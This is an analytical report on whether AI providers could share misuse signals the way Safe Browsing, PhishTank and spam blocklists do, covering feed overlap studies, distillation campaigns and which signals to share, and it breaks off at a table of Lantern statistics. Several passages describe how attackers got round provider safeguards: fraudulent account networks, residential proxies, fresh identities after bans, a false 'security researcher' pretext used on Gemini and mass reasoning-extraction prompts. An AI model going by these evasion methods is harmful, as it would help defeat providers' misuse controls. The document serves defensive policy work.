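# Sharing misuse signals among AI providers: lessons from Safe Browsing, PhishTank and spam blocklists

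## How Safe Browsing, PhishTank and spam blocklists work

Google Safe Browsing, PhishTank and spam blocklists collect warnings about harmful websites and mail servers and pass them to software that can act on them. The oldest of these services date from the late 1990s. A mail server checks a spam blocklist before it accepts a message, and a browser checks Safe Browsing before it opens a page. Several organisations share each service by contributing warnings, receiving them, or both. AI providers (companies that give others access to an AI model through an app, a programming interface or a cloud platform) could in principle share warnings about the misuse they detect in a similar way. For example, a provider that catches a customer using its model to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or card numbers, could warn the other providers.

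An operator runs a shared service and decides what goes on its list. It works with signals, which are pieces of data that point to harmful activity, such as the address of a web page that imitates a bank's login page. Listing means adding an item to a blocklist, a list of items that the service's users block, warn about or treat with suspicion. For example, an operator may list the IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) of a home computer that malware has turned into a spam sender. A match occurs when a user of the service encounters a listed item, as when someone clicks a link in Chrome and the link's address is on Google's list. A false positive is a match or a listing that marks something harmless as harmful. Some blocklist operators list a whole range of IP addresses after seeing abuse from a few of them, as Lewis and Sergeant (2012) explain in *Overview of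 Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*. A business in the same range may then find its invoices bouncing.

### Spam blocklists

In 1997, two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise behaved objectionably. According to Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), they first distributed it as a feed for routers, so that a network could drop all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted to use the list against unwanted mail but weren't prepared to take a router feed, so the list moved to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into IP addresses. Mail servers already query DNS constantly, and the answers are very small. Levine credits Rand and Vixie with the DNS version, while Spamhaus Technology's *Busting Blocklist Myths* (2021) credits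 Eric Ziegast, who worked with Vixie at the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), the organisation behind the list.

The method has barely changed since. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 offers a message to a mail server that uses a blocklist published under the name bad.example.com.

1. The server reverses the order of the four numbers in the sender's address, which gives 99.2.0.192. (An IP address runs from the general to the specific and a DNS name runs the other way, hence the reversal.)
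2. It adds the name of the blocklist and sends an ordinary DNS query for 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. If the address is on the list, the reply is a code in the form of an IP address, conventionally 127.0.0.2. The code does not lead to the sender or to any other machine on the internet. If the address is not on the list, the server gets the standard DNS error for a name that does not exist.
4. The server can also request a text record with the reason for the listing, and paste that text into the refusal it sends back.

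Different codes can indicate different reasons for a listing. Spamhaus, probably the best-known operator today, combines several blocklists into one called Zen. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, 127.0.0.2 marks an address that Spamhaus has identified as a likely spam source or spammers' host, 127.0.0.4 marks a machine that shows signs of infection, and 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 marks an address that should not be sending mail directly at all, such as an ordinary home broadband line. A listing in that last category does not imply abuse, and Spamhaus warns website owners not to use it to block visitors, because they would shut out many legitimate users. Some codes report errors, such as 127.255.255.254 for a query that arrives through a public DNS service, and a mail server must not treat those as listings.

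According to Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*, Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998, and its first blocklist followed in 2001. That list was built on manual investigations, and automated lists came later. Software now monitors working mail servers and spamtraps, mailboxes that no real person uses, so any mail they receive is suspect. Internet service providers contribute ranges of their own IP addresses that should not be sending mail, and outsiders can submit suspicious items through a web portal, but Spamhaus decides what to list. In 2021 Spamhaus Technology, its commercial sister company, said listing took under 20 seconds from detection.

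The recipients are mail servers. Spamhaus' *Strengthening trust and safety across the internet*, a page updated in November 2026, reports 4.5 billion protected mailboxes. Mailbox owners normally see nothing, because the server rejects the message before delivery. The sender gets a bounce message that gives the reason.

### PhishTank

OpenDNS, then a company of ten people in San Francisco, opened PhishTank in October 2006. In *OpenDNS Fills the PhishTank* (Naraine, 2006), the company's chief executive, David Ulevitch, said that the big security firms collected phishing data but never shared it, and that PhishTank would share its data. Anyone who registers can submit a suspicious web address. The system takes a screenshot of the page, and other registered users vote on whether it is a phishing site. On 5 October 2006, users submitted 775 sites, of which 462 passed the vote.

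The number of votes a site needs depends on the voters' records, and one vote is never enough, according to PhishTank's *FAQ*. Talos, the threat-intelligence arm of the network company Cisco, now runs the service. PhishTank was still receiving submissions in 2026, with ID numbers above 9.4 million.

PhishTank's *Developer Information* describes a downloadable file, updated every hour, that contains only community-verified addresses that are still online. Anyone may use the data for free, including for commercial purposes, whether or not they contribute. PhishTank contrasts this with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that distributes the reports it collects to paying members.

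PhishTank provides data that others have to build into a browser extension, a mail filter or a security product. That product determines what the end user sees. PhishTank has no warning page of its own and no users in the way Chrome does, and its operators write that it "is not protection".

A listing that was correct when PhishTank made it can still hurt a site after it goes out of date, and this kind of false positive is easy to overlook. In *Does Cisco own PhishTank?*, a post on a Cisco forum, RussellDymond described an Australian college website he looked after, which attackers had compromised in March 2023. He restored a clean backup the same day, but about ten months later PhishTank still listed the site as a phishing site. The instructions for disputing a listing start from the site's page on PhishTank, and he reported that he could not register an account to use them. This is one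 administrator's account of one case.

### Safe Browsing

Google launched Safe Browsing in 2005 to combat phishing, then extended it to cover malware in 2006 and other unwanted software in 2014. Google's own systems find thousands of unsafe sites a day and add them to its lists, and no outside body votes on them.

VentureBeat's *Google Safe Browsing now protects over 3 billion devices* (2017) names Chrome, Firefox, Safari and internet service providers as the main recipients of Safe Browsing's lists. Google also uses the lists in its search engine, mail service, advertising business and Android system, and other developers can query them free for non-commercial purposes. Safe Browsing now protects more than five billion devices, up from three billion in 2017, according to Google's *Making the world’s information safely accessible*. 9to5Google's *Google touts 2x phishing, scam protection by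 enabling Chrome’s Enhanced Safe Browsing* (2025) reported that over a billion Chrome users had switched on Enhanced Protection by February 2025. This mode sends Google more data in exchange for deeper checks.

For most of its history, Safe Browsing's standard mode used a copy of the list on the user's device, which Chrome updated every 30 to 60 minutes. By 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024), so many were gone before the next update. Chrome now checks most unfamiliar addresses against Google's servers when the user visits them. It sends only part of a scrambled version of the address, so Google does not learn which page the user is opening.

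When a site matches the list, the user sees a full-page red warning and must click past it to reach the site. Google also notifies site owners when it finds that their site has been compromised, and offers to help them repair it. A listed site's owner is therefore much better informed than the college administrator was.

### Who decides what happens to a listed item

In all of these services, the operator publishes a list and each recipient decides what to do about the entries. Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines for blocklist operators state plainly that a blocklist blocks nothing unless someone uses it. Its operator is publishing an opinion, and the mail administrator who chooses to act on that opinion is responsible for the consequences.

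The recipient does have options. Spamhaus tells mail administrators that they can reject a listed message outright or accept it and tag it for further filtering. Some filters add a listing to a score along with other evidence. Talos, which runs PhishTank, treats a PhishTank verdict as just one factor when it decides what to block for Cisco's customers, because it draws on hundreds of other sources. With Safe Browsing the browser maker chooses whether to use the lists, and the person at the keyboard can override the warning. (Recipients are not entirely free, though. Google requires developers who use its lists to word their warnings in a particular way and to credit Google.)

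The arrangement is useful because organizations can use the same data even if they differ in how much legitimate mail they are willing to lose. A bank may accept losing some to keep malware out, while a newspaper that relies on tips from strangers may not.

In practice, however, most recipients largely leave the decision to the blocklists. Levine describes a common setup in which the mail server checks its blocklists one by one and rejects the connection at the first hit, without anyone looking at the message. Servers that query a combined list usually treat any answer as a listing, whatever the code, so they treat a home broadband line the same as a known spammer.

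The clearest evidence that mail servers follow blocklists automatically comes from lists that closed down. Some operators, tired of answering queries for a dead service, listed every address on the internet to force administrators to stop using it. Any server that followed the list automatically would then refuse all its incoming mail, whereas an administrator weighing each listing would have seen that the list was broken. Lewis and Sergeant wrote in 2012 that tens of thousands of sites used popular blocklists and did not monitor them well. Spamhaus warns that a typing error can also block mail, because a server set to query a misspelt version of Spamhaus's name may get an answer from an unrelated domain and read it as a listing.

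A mail administrator typically decides once, at setup, to use a blocklist, and the blocklist's operator then decides what to block. Senders can't easily tell who made which decision. mail.com's *Blocked by Spamhaus* tells customers that every provider using the blocklist will return messages from a listed address. Because one operator's lists cover billions of mailboxes, a listing is close to a ban, even though no single body has formally imposed one. Safe Browsing has a similar effect because Chrome turns it on by default, although users can override its warnings, which softens the effect somewhat.

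Talos is the exception. It can treat a listing as an opinion because it has other evidence and people to weigh it, while the operator of a small mail server has neither. The number of organisations using a service probably matters less here than whether each can judge a listing for itself.

### The question for AI providers

Which parts of this design depend on the signal being a public web address or a server?

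Spamhaus already lists hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of a piece of data, for malware files, email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets. Hashed account details could be looked up in much the same way, with codes giving the reason for each listing. Some of what an AI provider finds will be public addresses, such as a phishing page that a customer built with the provider's model, and the provider could report those to the existing services today.

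Other parts of these systems look harder to transfer to AI providers. The address 192.0.2.99 identifies the same place on the network to every mail server, but an account number at one AI provider doesn't identify the customer at another. To recognise the same customer, providers would have to compare something that stays the same across providers, such as an email address, a phone number, a payment card or a habitual way of working. Some of these are personal data, unlike the web address of a fake bank, so publishing them in a free hourly download would raise privacy concerns.

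People other than the reporter can also check a suspect web page. PhishTank's volunteers can vote on it because any of them can open it. Google can scan it, and the site's owner can point to a clean copy and ask for another review. Normally, only the provider that hosts a conversation between a customer and a model can see it. Other providers would be acting on a report they cannot test, about a person who may not know the report exists.

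## Establishing whether AI providers would gain from sharing

A shared service is worth building only if one provider often knows something that another provider needs but lacks. Researchers have measured this fairly directly for phishing. The evidence for AI misuse is less direct, and nearly all of the good evidence concerns one kind of misuse.

### Take-down companies that kept their lists private

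Banks hire take-down companies to get fake copies of their websites removed. When a company learns of a fake site, it asks the web host or domain registrar to take it offline. In the late 2000s these companies believed they did this within a few hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, then at the University of Cambridge, repeatedly found that the fake sites stayed up for a few days on average.

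The researchers found the explanation in their own data, as Clayton describes in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. Two take-down companies, A and B, each sent the researchers a feed (a continually updated list) of phishing addresses but didn't share their feeds with each other. If A found a site that imitated one of B's banks, A had no contract to remove it and B didn't know it existed, so it stayed up.

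This gave the researchers an unusually good vantage point. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, combined six months of the two companies' feeds with feeds from other sources, and monitored every site until it disappeared. They could then compare the sites a company knew about with the sites it should have known about. An earlier talk, Moore and Clayton (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, gives the figures for October to December 2007:

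| | A's 53 client banks | B's 66 client banks |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites imitating them | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Sites the company never learned of | 2,219 (31%) | 115 (5%) |
| Sites others found before the company did | 2,225 (31%) | 80 (4%) |
| Mean lifetime if only the company knew | 13.1 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Mean lifetime if only others knew | 112.2 hours | 42.9 hours |

The sites A missed seem to have lasted longer because A didn't know about them, not because they were harder to remove. A learned of some sites late, on average 41 hours after someone else did, and these lasted 38 hours longer than the sites only A knew about. That is roughly what we'd expect if A's ignorance kept them up. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, reported the same pattern for a brand owner that pursued its own impersonators. Fake sites on free web hosts lasted 4.3 hours on average when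 the brand owner knew about them and 114.7 hours when it didn't.

Over the full six months, not knowing about a site at all added an average of about five days to its life, and finding out late added about two. A minority of very long-lived sites pulls these means up. In the 2007 figures, the median lifetime of a site unknown to A was only 20 hours. For sites unknown to B, it was zero, so at least half of them were already dead when the researchers first looked.

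The researchers also estimated that the gap costs $326 million a year. To work out how many people fall for a phishing site, Moore and Clayton used sites that had left their visitor statistics publicly readable, and counted visits to the "thank you" page that victims see after handing over their details. This gave about 8.5 victims per site per day. They multiplied that by the extra days, the number of sites and the research firm Gartner's estimate that each victim costs $572. For A's banks, the result was $62 million in one quarter, out of a total exposure of $117 million. Clayton's six-month figure for the same banks was $163 million, which doubles to $326 million for a year.

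I would not lean on this number, in the sense that a designer might be tempted to.

Moore and Clayton called their cost model the "product of several fuzzy estimates". Only 200 of the 414 sets of details they recovered from phishing sites looked genuine. The model also assumes that a site catches as many victims on its fifth day as on its second. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern tested part of this assumption by matching phishing sites from September 2008 with the spam that advertised them. For about 70% of the ordinary sites, spam was still going out within a day of the site's removal, or later. Threatpost quoted the researchers as saying this made them more confident in their estimate. But only 3% of the spam for ordinary sites, by volume, went out more than a day after the site's detection. If the number of victims tracks the volume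 of spam, a site's later days cause much smaller losses than the model implies.

A's banks also stood to gain far more from sharing than B's. Clayton put the six-month cost of not sharing at $3.5 million for B's banks, about a fiftieth of the figure for A's. B seemed to have the better feed, though Clayton thought this might be partly because A's clients were bigger, and both companies missed a larger share of sites for banks that phishers attacked often. Either way, B had little reason to give its list to A. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, argued in a comment on the blog post that forced sharing would drive the best companies out of the market, since they'd be giving away what they had paid to find. Paying contributors is one possible answer. Moore tried to persuade the companies to share and failed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains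 how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

The lifetimes date from 2007. Google has found that most unsafe sites now vanish within minutes, so few would last long enough for a two-day delay to matter. The finding that carries over better is that a competent company can miss a third of what it is paid to find without noticing, because it can't count what it hasn't seen.

### Why low overlap is hard to interpret

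Security feeds commonly miss entries that other feeds list. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes, mainly from December 2017 to July 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning networks for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that tried to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and malware. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

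The low overlap between these feeds could mean that each one catches things the others miss, which would be a reason to pool them. But a feed full of mistakes would also overlap little with the others.

Li and colleagues could check this for the scanning feeds using a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million largely unused IP addresses whose incoming traffic is recorded. Over three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. These included 85% of the addresses in the feeds, so most entries were probably right. But all nine scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of the scanners that the telescope recorded. Small samples from a huge population will barely overlap even if every entry is correct. Pooling helps in that situation, but the combined list still covers only a tiny share of the problem.

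Other entries were plainly wrong. Feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, and 12 of the 47 contained addresses that should never appear on the public internet. The telescope confirmed only 8% of the entries in one scanning feed.

A third possibility, which seems especially relevant to AI providers, is that a signal can be correct but useless to everyone else. The largest malware feed came from Facebook and contained over 940,000 hashes, more than 99.99% of them in no other feed. Li and colleagues looked up a sample on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past more than 70 antivirus scanners. VirusTotal had records of about half of the sampled files, but none of its scanners flagged them as malicious. These could be false positives, but Li and colleagues suggest they may instead be threats aimed specifically at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions. Signals about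 people abusing a quirk of one AI provider's free trial would likewise be useless to other providers.

Different targets can't explain everything, though. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors whose subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators (IP addresses, domains and file hashes) appeared in both feeds. When an indicator appeared in both, the slower vendor typically listed it more than a month later, although this is based on a few dozen cases.

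Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank's list with one take-down company's private feed. They found 5,711 ordinary phishing sites in both, 2,585 only in PhishTank and 3,019 only in the company's feed, so about half the sites were in both. My guess is that the two lists overlapped this much because both were meant to catch the same narrow and highly visible kind of abuse.

An overlap figure therefore isn't enough to decide whether to pool. Someone also has to check a sample of the unshared entries to see whether they are correct and whether the other side would ever encounter them. Moore and Clayton's study is more convincing than most feed comparisons because they checked both, by visiting the sites and counting only those that imitated a company's own clients.

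### Evidence from AI providers

The best evidence that misuse crosses between AI providers comes from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but some providers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation attacks on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

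The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says that individual prompts could also look harmless, and that the pattern became clear only when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A provider that receives a small part of such a campaign might never see the pattern.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This confirmation is the most direct evidence on whether providers would gain from sharing, because it means that two companies exchanged information and recognised the same people. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases were confirmed this way.

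*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, names the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the models each one used. All six used models from at least two American providers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot used models from four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI). The agencies write that the companies deliberately spread their activity across providers to avoid detection at any single point, and that their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. One of the three actions the agencies recommend is to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

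Both sources have a stake in the accusations they make. Anthropic uses its post to argue for export controls on chips, and the agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until August and September 2025. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the general claim, which fits what Anthropic reported, but the details about specific models deserve some caution.

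A bigger difficulty is that the same actor can leave different traces at two providers. Bouwman and colleagues found that the two vendors had almost no indicators in common for the 22 attacker groups they both tracked. If Moonshot used one set of email addresses, cards and IP addresses for Claude and another for Gemini, Anthropic's list of banned accounts would not help Google find Moonshot's Gemini accounts.

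Different providers would probably see some of the same traces. Anthropic says that the distillers bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other leading models in bulk, so one reseller may well hold accounts with several providers. DeepSeek's accounts at Anthropic also shared payment methods, and their activity was synchronized. However, the agencies say that some resellers automatically obscure the data that identifies the user.

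Providers would also have to share signals quickly. When Anthropic banned an account in one of these networks, a new one replaced it, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A list of banned accounts would therefore soon be out of date. Details of the network behind them, such as its servers or payment methods, might stay useful for longer. But the network with more than 20,000 accounts also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a match on it could easily flag someone who had only bought cheap access. Targets can also change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

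### What providers already share

AI providers are not starting from nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American AI developers, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safeguards. The examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent) and poisoned training data.
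- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about potential attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The Forum describes the scope as narrow and focused on threats to national security and public safety, particularly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

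A distiller with thousands of fraudulent accounts seems to fit the second category. It's much less clear that a romance scammer does, because a scammer with an ordinary paid account has authorised access and may be asking the model for friendly messages without manipulating it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members have also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous biological and cyber work. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. Its web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists an issue brief from May 2026 and still gives the same three categories.

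The update doesn't say how many signals members exchanged, how quickly they did so, or whether a warning from one company ever led another to find something it had missed. Neither the update nor the original announcement mentions lists of banned accounts. The update's examples are mostly about how attacks work, and much less about who carries them out.

Some sharing may also happen outside the Forum's published categories. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators of distillation to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, but it didn't tie this to those categories. It also didn't specify which indicators it shared or what the recipients did with them. Whether competitors may act together to shut out a rival is a separate legal question.

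### Which harms the evidence covers

There is a strong case that the same actors distill models from several providers. Each provider is also a target, so a useful warning would protect the company that receives it. It is still unknown how often one provider's signals would match anything at another.

Sharing jailbreaks, by contrast, can help even if no attacker ever uses two providers. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model and see at once whether it works, whereas it can't check an account report. The Forum's members evidently find the exchange worthwhile, although they have not published figures on how many jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another.

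There is little evidence that ordinary criminals move between providers, as when a customer loses an account for writing phishing messages with a model and signs up elsewhere. This must happen sometimes, since opening an account with another provider takes minutes. But the advisory and Anthropic's post are both about well-funded companies harvesting model outputs at scale, so they are poor evidence of how a small-time fraudster behaves. The fraudster might instead give up, return to the same provider under a new name, or download an open model and run it where no provider can see, and sharing between providers would not help in any of those cases.

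There is even less evidence that providers would gain from sharing signals about individuals who discuss plans for violence. Frequency may be the wrong test here, because a single case could matter more than thousands of distillation accounts. But wrongly reporting someone to every major provider would also do much more harm in these cases, so rare but serious cases don't justify sharing by default.

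### Measuring the gain before building anything

Moore and Clayton's cost formula suggests what AI providers would need to find out. For a given kind of misuse, the gain to a provider from another's signals is roughly:

actors active at both providers × share of them that the signals would identify × days of misuse avoided × harm per day

With phishing sites the second term was close to one, because a fake bank site has the same web address for everybody. With AI accounts it could be anywhere between zero and one, and the whole case for sharing account signals depends on it. The evidence on distillation provides a fair amount of information about the first term but very little about the other three.

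Two providers could estimate the middle terms without setting up a permanent service. Each would give a trusted outsider a protected list of the accounts it had banned over, say, six months, with the date and reason for each ban and identifying details such as email address, phone number and payment card. The outsider would count how many of one provider's banned customers also had accounts at the other, and measure how long those accounts stayed active after the first ban. Reviewers at the second provider would then check a sample of the matched accounts for misuse of its model, since a match could also result from a shared card or a customer who behaves well there.

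The count would miss anyone who used different details at each provider, so it would understate how many actors operate at more than one. But it would be a fair estimate of what sharing those details could achieve, which is what the designer needs to know. The results should be reported separately for each kind of misuse and each provider. An average over companies A and B would have hidden that one was missing nearly a third of its phishing sites and the other only a twentieth.

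## Choosing which signals to share

When an AI provider bans a customer for fraud, it still holds the customer's email address, the payment card behind the account, the IP addresses the customer connected from and perhaps thousands of messages. Some of this could help another provider find the same fraudster. Some of it would mostly expose people who did nothing wrong. Four tests help a designer decide what to send:

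1. Can the recipient check the signal independently, or must it take the sender's word?
2. How long does the signal stay valid?
3. How cheaply can an attacker change it?
4. How many innocent people share it?

The last three tests are connected. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, describe a ranking called the Pyramid of Pain, which orders the traces attackers leave by how much trouble it takes to change them. File hashes are at the bottom, because a trivial edit to a file gives it a new hash. IP addresses and domain names come next, and the attacker's tools and methods are at the top. Signals near the top last longer, since attackers are slow to give up a method that works, but they are also less precise, so more innocent activity looks like them. No signal does well on everything:

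| Signal | Can the recipient check it? | How long is it valid? | Attacker's cost to change it | Innocent people who share it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Yes, by visiting the page | Often minutes | Low | Few, mainly owners of hacked sites | Share at once |
| Server's IP address | Partly, from its own traffic | Until the attacker moves | Low | Sometimes many | Share with an expiry date |
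| File hash | Yes, with a copy of the file | Indefinitely, but it may stop matching | Very low | Almost none | Share |
| Jailbreak prompt | Yes, on its own model | Until the model changes | Low | Researchers and curious users | Share to repair models, not to accuse users |
| Customer's network address | Partly, from its own logs | Until the customer switches proxy | Very low | Often many | Share only with other signals |
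| Email address | Only whether it has the same customer | Until the next sign-up | Almost nothing | Few | Share after serious bans |
| Phone number or payment card | Only whether it has the same customer | Usually longer than an email address | Moderate, but low with stolen or virtual cards | Theft victims, families, colleagues | Share after serious bans |
| Behaviour pattern | Yes, in its own logs | As long as the method works | High for a method, low for fixed wording | Depends on the pattern | Share, and test before use |
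| Conversation content | It can read it but often can't judge it | No fixed limit | Almost nothing | Anyone the messages mention | Keep private by default |
| Finished threat report | Partly | Longer for methods than for addresses | High for methods | Few, if well edited | Share widely |

### Web addresses, IP addresses and file hashes

Web addresses pass the first test easily, which makes up for their short lifespan. An attacker can register a new domain for very little, although Paine and colleagues note that finding an available name that resembles the target's takes slightly more effort. The innocent people at risk are mainly the owners of hacked sites, like the Australian college on PhishTank's list. Sharing a phishing page's address also reveals nothing about the conversation that produced the page.

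An IP address is harder to judge. Recipients can see what the address does on their own networks, but several users may share it, and the harm to them depends on how the recipient responds to a match. Even a server that controls malware may be a hacked machine that still runs its normal services.

File hashes are the most precise of the three, since two different files will practically never have the same one. They are weak on the third test, and AI has made that weakness worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. A hash of the old version would still correctly identify that version, but it would not match any malware the operation was still using.

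Hashes work much better for files that people pass on unchanged, such as known images of child abuse or the videos in the technology industry's shared database of terrorist content.

All three kinds of signal need some context. Paine and colleagues write that a signal without it is "not much use for network defence". If the sender says what the signal relates to, when it was last seen in use and how long it should remain valid, the recipient can decide whether to log, monitor or block a match.

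### Why a conversation is harder to check than a web page

Anyone can open a phishing page, and a copy of a bank's login page on a domain the bank doesn't own is close to proof of phishing. But a conversation with an AI model is private. Provider A could send provider B a transcript, but that would expose everything the customer wrote, and B might still be unable to tell whether it was misuse, because that often depends on who is asking and why.

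Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives several examples. APT31, a hacking group based in China, told Google's Gemini model that it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool, then had the model analyse ways of attacking specific American targets. A real researcher with the targets' permission might send the same prompt. The malware HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write some of its code. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the prompt stored in the malware isn't malicious in itself, and someone who saw it without the malware would be unlikely to object.

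The decisive evidence of misuse is often outside the conversation. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, it sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. The phishing established that the searches were misuse, since a salesperson also looks up email addresses.

Biology is harder still, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. After reviewing five such cases, Anthropic concluded that providers can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work of this kind, and that they also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

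If A reports a customer who also has an account at B, B has one check of its own, which is to look at what the customer did there. This won't show whether A was right, but B mainly needs to know whether the customer is misusing B's model. B can't do this if it keeps no record of the conversations. One reseller in Anthropic's report hid its customers' requests by using a service that promised not to retain them.

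A designer should therefore start with signals that lead to something B can examine, either in public or in its own records.

### What AI providers could share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share jailbreak prompts. These are the easiest signals to share because recipients can test them and they don't need to include personal data. But attackers can easily replace them. Anthropic caught one AI company testing more than 12,000 techniques for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, then using the successful ones in a larger campaign. Safety researchers and curious users also try jailbreaks, so having sent one is weak evidence against a person. Providers should treat a shared jailbreak as a flaw to fix in their own models.

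The network addresses that customers connect from do badly on three of the tests. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it has measured, using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that connected through residential proxies. These proxies route traffic through ordinary home connections, so a list of the addresses would include uninvolved households. Network addresses can still support other evidence. Anthropic linked one reseller's account to a group of accounts it had already banned, because the operators of both logged in through the same proxies. But the reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

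Email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards seem more promising, because each one usually belongs to one customer, who may use it with every provider. But a determined attacker won't reuse them. Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual cards. After Anthropic banned another operator in May 2026, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities. These signals will mostly catch people who are careless or don't expect a ban.

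These identifiers can also point to a victim. Distillers and their resellers often pay with stolen cards, so listing a card could cause trouble for its real owner. Stolen access keys cause the same problem. In one case, criminals took a company's key to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that reported the account's owner would have reported the company whose key was stolen. Hashing identifiers before sharing them can protect privacy, but it doesn't correct a mistake about who was responsible. A provider should share them only after a serious ban, and only if it has reason to think they belong to the offender.

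Behaviour patterns are probably the most useful signals that AI providers aren't yet known to exchange routinely. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. Another provider could search its logs for that instruction, regardless of the names on the accounts. Alibaba could reword the instruction in minutes. But a distiller can't easily do without large numbers of requests that draw out a model's reasoning, so a pattern that detects those requests should stay useful for longer.

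The recipient can also measure how many innocent customers a pattern catches. In one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, the attackers told Gemini to keep its thinking in the user's language. Many people who don't speak English might reasonably ask for that. A provider that received this pattern could first test it on a sample of ordinary traffic, then narrow it, for example by requiring a minimum volume of prompts.

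Finding good patterns takes a lot of work. In January 2023, AlienVault, an open collection of threat data, held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type but described the methods of only 631 groups, according to Paine and colleagues. AI providers have begun this work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and extended its detection to the high-risk behaviour it found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, but the kinds of signal they share aren't public.

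Conversation content is the signal least suited to routine sharing. It is hard to interpret, and it can contain the private data of people who never dealt with the provider. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. If Anthropic had shared that traffic as evidence of distillation, it would have passed the customers' data to another company. A short extract that the attacker wrote, such as a standing instruction to the model, is much safer to share.

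Finished threat reports include the explanation that single signals lack, and an editor can remove information about bystanders. But they are slow to appear. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted as far back as December 2025. Other providers can still learn the methods it describes, but a provider that wants others to act on an IP address should send the address first and the report later.

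### Lantern

The closest precedent for sharing signals about people is Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023. Twenty-eight technology companies and three financial institutions had joined by the end of 2025, according to the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. The signals they share can include names, dates of birth and contact details (BSR, *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, 2023).

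In 2025 the members shared 983,602 signals:

| Type of signal | Number | Share of total |
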